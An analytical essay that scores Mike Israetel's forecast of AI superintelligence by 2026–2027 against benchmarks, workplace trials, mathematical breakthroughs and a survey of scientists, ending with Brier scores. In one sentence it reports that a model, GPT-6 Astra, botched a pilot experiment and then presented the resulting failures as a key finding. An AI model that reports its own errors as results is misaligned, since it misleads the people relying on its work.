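Ord was impressed when AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, because the disproof connected areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But mathematicians also decide which questions are interesting and invent new branches of the subject, and he had not yet seen AI do that. This limitation matters less for Israetel's forecast than it might seem, because much useful invention consists of solving problems people have already posed.

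### Why physical power comes later

Israetel expects slower progress in the physical world. "Atoms are harder than bits, man," he told Shapira. An AI in a data centre can think as fast as its chips allow, but it can't dig for raw materials. In his example, killer robots would have no way to mine the lithium and tantalum for new processors. By his estimate, the world is hundreds of millions or even billions of robots short of what AI would need to do without people. He says automation of the whole chain, from mining to manufacturing, is "much closer to zero" than to complete. He therefore expects AI to become physically independent years after it becomes superintelligent.

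Shapira objected that AI can already pay millions of people online to act as its bodies. Israetel agreed, and said that if an AI could persuade enough followers to keep the mines and factories running, the danger "might just be a matter of a few years". His later dates therefore depend partly on how persuasive AI becomes, which is a digital capability rather than a physical one.

The slogan also counts against his earlier dates, because AI research depends on atoms too. O'Shei argues that an engineering team working several times faster still has to wait for cluster time and electricity to test its ideas. Israetel applies physical limits to robot armies but says little about how they might slow a foom.

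### Bodies, understanding and learning on the job

Specialists had pressed Israetel on related points in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview in December 2025. The interview's notes list chapters on whether intelligence needs a body, whether AI understands anything, and the "live learning problem". He touched on all three five months later in the debate with Shapira.

The case for needing a body draws on work by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In the 1960s Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and argued that human intelligence depends on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. Harnad later asked how symbols could mean anything to a machine that only connects them to other symbols, like someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Israetel partly agrees about the present. He told Shapira that AI which takes in live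 video and helps people act on it has not yet had its "iPhone moment", and he compared today's products to the mobile phones of 1997. But he thinks this will delay physical work, not superintelligence. That is consistent with his definition, which covers only computer work.

The notes cite John Searle's Chinese Room on whether machines can understand. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written answers convince people outside that he knows the language. Israetel judges understanding by what a system can explain. He told Shapira that ChatGPT doesn't just refuse to make pornography but "understands why", since it can describe the legal and publicity risks to OpenAI. Searle would not have accepted that as proof. The dispute hardly affects the timeline, because a machine that designed excellent drugs without understanding them would still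 meet Israetel's definition.

Learning on the job is a more serious problem for his dates. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed once training ends, so although it can keep notes, it doesn't build up experience over months as a new employee does. Israetel told Shapira that a superintelligence would have "live learning" and would be constantly aware of what it was doing, but he assumed the ability to learn this way without saying when AI would acquire it.

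Ord thinks the gap could last well beyond the arrival of superintelligence. He compares such a system to a graduate who has more raw ability than anyone in the firm but lacks the experience to run it. He thinks catching up could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, though many copies pooling what they learn might shorten that. Israetel's "narrow ASI" could arrive on time without this experience, but the AI he expects in 2028, which would be superintelligent "by almost every measure", probably could not.

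## How the predictions stand in December 2026

By early December 2026, most of the predictions in Israetel's February post about AI's abilities have come true, but most of those about their effect on the world have not. A wave of discoveries began towards the end of the year, as he forecast, but mainly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The rest of science probably won't catch up in the few weeks left of 2026.

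### How much computer work AI can do

The post requires AI to do "many important types" of computer work. The Remote Labor Index is a good test of this because it uses jobs that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept its work.

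The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this gain alone showed that the model could do work no AI could do before.

Some of the rise comes from improvements to the systems around the models. By July, the testers had added a second agent that opened the finished files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent faulty work back. That doesn't weaken Israetel's case, since he was predicting what AI would be able to do, with or without such help. But GPT-5.5, the model he described in May as superintelligent by 2021 standards, completed only 6.3% of these jobs acceptably in July.

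AI does worse by a regular employer's standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe giving models their colleagues' real tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and her co-authors still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

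*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none met the employee standard. The group had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

It is fair to count this part of the post as met. Israetel's prediction was about many types of work, not whole jobs, and roughly two in five varied freelance projects is many, though not most.

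### How fast it works

The post also says AI will work "at orders of magnitude of human speed", and the plural implies at least a hundred times as fast. A striking example from this autumn is in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), where Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the "seed" numbers behind widely used US cryptography standards in under half an hour. The National Security Agency had supplied these numbers without explanation, and some people suspected a back door. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, but human searchers had followed an employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

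Comparing hours of work is fairer than comparing three years with half an hour, which would overstate the AI's advantage because nobody was searching around the clock. At a hundred times human speed, half an hour of AI work equals 50 hours of human work. The searchers had quite possibly spent more than that between them and still failed.

Fable 5.2 is slower on long tasks. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that it averaged 45 minutes per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis and took over four minutes to begin answering. If it spent 45 minutes on the median freelance project, it would be about 15 times as fast as the professional, which is one order of magnitude rather than two. Running many copies at once would increase total output but wouldn't finish a single job sooner. The speed condition therefore holds for some kinds of work and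 narrowly fails for others, unless "orders of magnitude" was a figure of speech.

### How good the work is

Israetel also expected quality "comparable or above" the human level. Mathematics is the clearest case, and the results below show AI performing well above that level.

The best evidence for medicine is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Specialists would probably have done better than generalists on the hardest cases, but that is a weaker objection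 to the AI's lead on the typical ones.

Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, tried the model on several kinds of work in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. It turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console by reading the code of the two apps that control it. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, a job Mollick thought would have taken people months. But its first version of the course was joyless and its second was childish, and Mollick had to point out both problems.

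*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) shows a different kind of weakness, which is inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues at Google built the test from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the same question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide a model's worst performance because they measure its best.

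The exam somewhat exaggerates the problem because it was developed from questions that some model had already got wrong. Even so, an employer would worry about a person who reliably solved research problems but failed one easy question in seven. Israetel's "comparable" holds if it refers to a typical attempt but looks doubtful as a description of dependability.

### Discoveries towards the end of the year

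Israetel also predicted that a "cornucopia" of AI-powered discoveries would open "notably toward the end of 2026". After he wrote this, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats that result as proof that AI can contribute significantly to mathematical research. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) said AI's greatest mathematical successes still came from the questions Erdős had left behind. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 576 of 1,221 such questions as resolved by mid-October, but it doesn't separate AI's solutions from people's.

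On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they fully solve 63% of those problems and solve special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

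One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture is that all the function's important zeros lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved the weaker result that none of them lies beyond a certain distance from the line. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), said he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

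Six weeks later, on 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis itself using the company's internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent only to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

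In May, Israetel told Shapira that by the end of 2026 people would be saying "Holy shit". *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this phrase, repeated four times, as the title of his blog post about that week in November. Aaronson wrote that the week was very much how he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity.

djbinder's figures make the scale easier to judge. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. At that rate, mathematicians and their AI systems are settling famous problems 16 times as fast as in the best earlier year. In mathematics, then, Israetel was right about the timing and right that the pace would be "radically" beyond the old one.

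The results in other fields are much more modest. Mowshowitz mentions that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, whose methods are close to those of mathematics. In engineering, Anthropic calls the model's designs for hardware devices "promising", which suggests that they are not yet finished breakthroughs. Microsoft's diagnosis study is good news for patients, but it involves recognising known diseases rather than discovering something new about biology. Israetel's forecast fits mathematics and computer science very well, but his word "scientific" also covers many other fields.

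### The pace of invention

The last part of the post, a radical speed-up in invention and daily life, has not yet followed from the mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of October's results. He thought complaining about this missed the point, since people who understood all 372 papers would surely find uses for some of the ideas. That may well happen, but it takes time, and Israetel's dates are close.

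The matrix result shows that a theorem can be far from practical use. For matrices a million numbers wide, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would in theory cut the work about fivefold. But a method with a better exponent can also have a much larger fixed overhead, which might cancel the gain at any size people use.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain about AI's effect on their work. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used AI every day. In a 45-hour week, someone who saved seven hours and spent them all on the same work would get about 18% more done. That is a large gain for a single technology, but it isn't radical in Israetel's sense.

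About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to be producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them, so the bottleneck has moved to experiments and checking. Israetel was right to expect more ideas, but untested hypotheses aren't inventions, and more ideas alone can't speed up a laboratory that is already busy. The survey came out in September, before the biggest mathematical results, but those would have done little to reduce biologists' backlogs.

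This part of the post remains unmet. Outside mathematics and neighbouring fields, there is little sign yet of the industrial revolution that Israetel foresaw.

### His own list of failures

In May, Israetel complained that AI could not yet handle his email or schedule, though he thought it was "rapidly approaching" that point. His company was also holding off on using AI for fitness advice, because anything the company tells customers has to meet a "doctorate level standard".

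The complaint about email and scheduling probably still holds for an assistant that Israetel could leave alone. Sorting an inbox well requires judging what matters to its owner, and Epoch AI's staff found that models did worse on open-ended tasks involving judgment than on clearly defined ones. But an AI could surely take over much of an inbox if someone checked its decisions, judging by what Fable 5.2 did for Mollick. He told it to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, began setting up scheduled tasks and prompted him for permission to send out requests for records. He stopped it before it ran anything for real, but thought that a few hours of human help a week could fill the gaps.

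Israetel's complaint about AI's grasp of how bodies move came with a small example. Shapira had followed an AI's pull-up tips for a month and showed Israetel a video. Israetel praised the pull but noticed that Shapira never lowered himself into a full dead hang, which Israetel considered the best way to build muscle. Shapira avoided the full hang because of his loose ligaments, so the AI's advice may have been reasonable for him.

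*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that vision is still a weak point for AI models. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less on vision than on text. But Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots from camera images well enough to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, even though Anthropic never trained it on some of the tasks it attempted. Models may soon be able to judge a stranger's deadlift.

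### What is not yet due

Israetel's 2027 predictions about longevity drugs and microprocessors have more than a year to run. The drug prediction may be hard to score even then, because nobody can show within a year that a new drug makes people live longer. A judge would have to decide whether a result in mice or a change in a marker of ageing was enough. The processor prediction is just as vague. Israetel spoke of "restructuring our understanding of what a microprocessor is", so a chip that AI helped to lay out would not satisfy it.

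His dates for broad superintelligence and working robots are even further off. Fable 5.2's handling of robots is an encouraging sign for the robot forecast, but it doesn't show much about whether manufacturers can build enough of them.

### Putting numbers on the forecast

No one is known to have publicly scored the February post. Shapira came closest in May, when he read it aloud, called Israetel's timelines "pretty short" and didn't challenge either year. Israetel's latest known comments on the forecast are from that same conversation, which took place before the autumn's discoveries.

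One way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Israetel gave no percentages, so the ones here are illustrative. "Likely" means a 70% chance that ASI arrives by the end of 2026, and "almost certainly" means a 95% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027.

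A lenient judge would consider only range, speed and quality, forgive the lapses described above, and say that ASI has arrived. The 2026 prediction would then score (0.70 − 1)², or 0.09. A strict judge would also require the radical change in invention and daily life, and would say that ASI hasn't arrived, making the score (0.70 − 0)², or 0.49. By the same formula, the 2027 prediction will score 0.0025 if ASI arrives in time and 0.9025 if it doesn't.

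| How the judge reads the post | Score for 2026 | Score for 2027 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, ASI already here in 2026 | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.046 |
| Strict, ASI arrives during 2027 | 0.49 | 0.0025 | 0.246 |
| Strict, ASI has not arrived by the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.9025 | 0.696 |

A lenient judge would call Israetel an excellent forecaster. Under the strict conditions, he would do about as well as someone who had said 50% both times if they came true in 2027, and far worse if they didn't. His "almost certainly", treated as 95%, would hurt his score most, because the penalty for being wrong at 95% is nearly twice the penalty at 70%.

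The score depends more on the definition than on the percentages. If "likely" meant 60%, the 2026 score would be 0.16 on the lenient reading and 0.36 on the strict one. If it meant 80%, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.64. Every lenient score is better than the coin-flipper's 0.25, and every strict score is worse.

Superintelligence usually means something more capable than either reading requires, and people who expect it soon still describe it as a future development. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded in the same week as the matrix multiplication proof, the podcaster defended his forecast that superintelligence would arrive by 2030.
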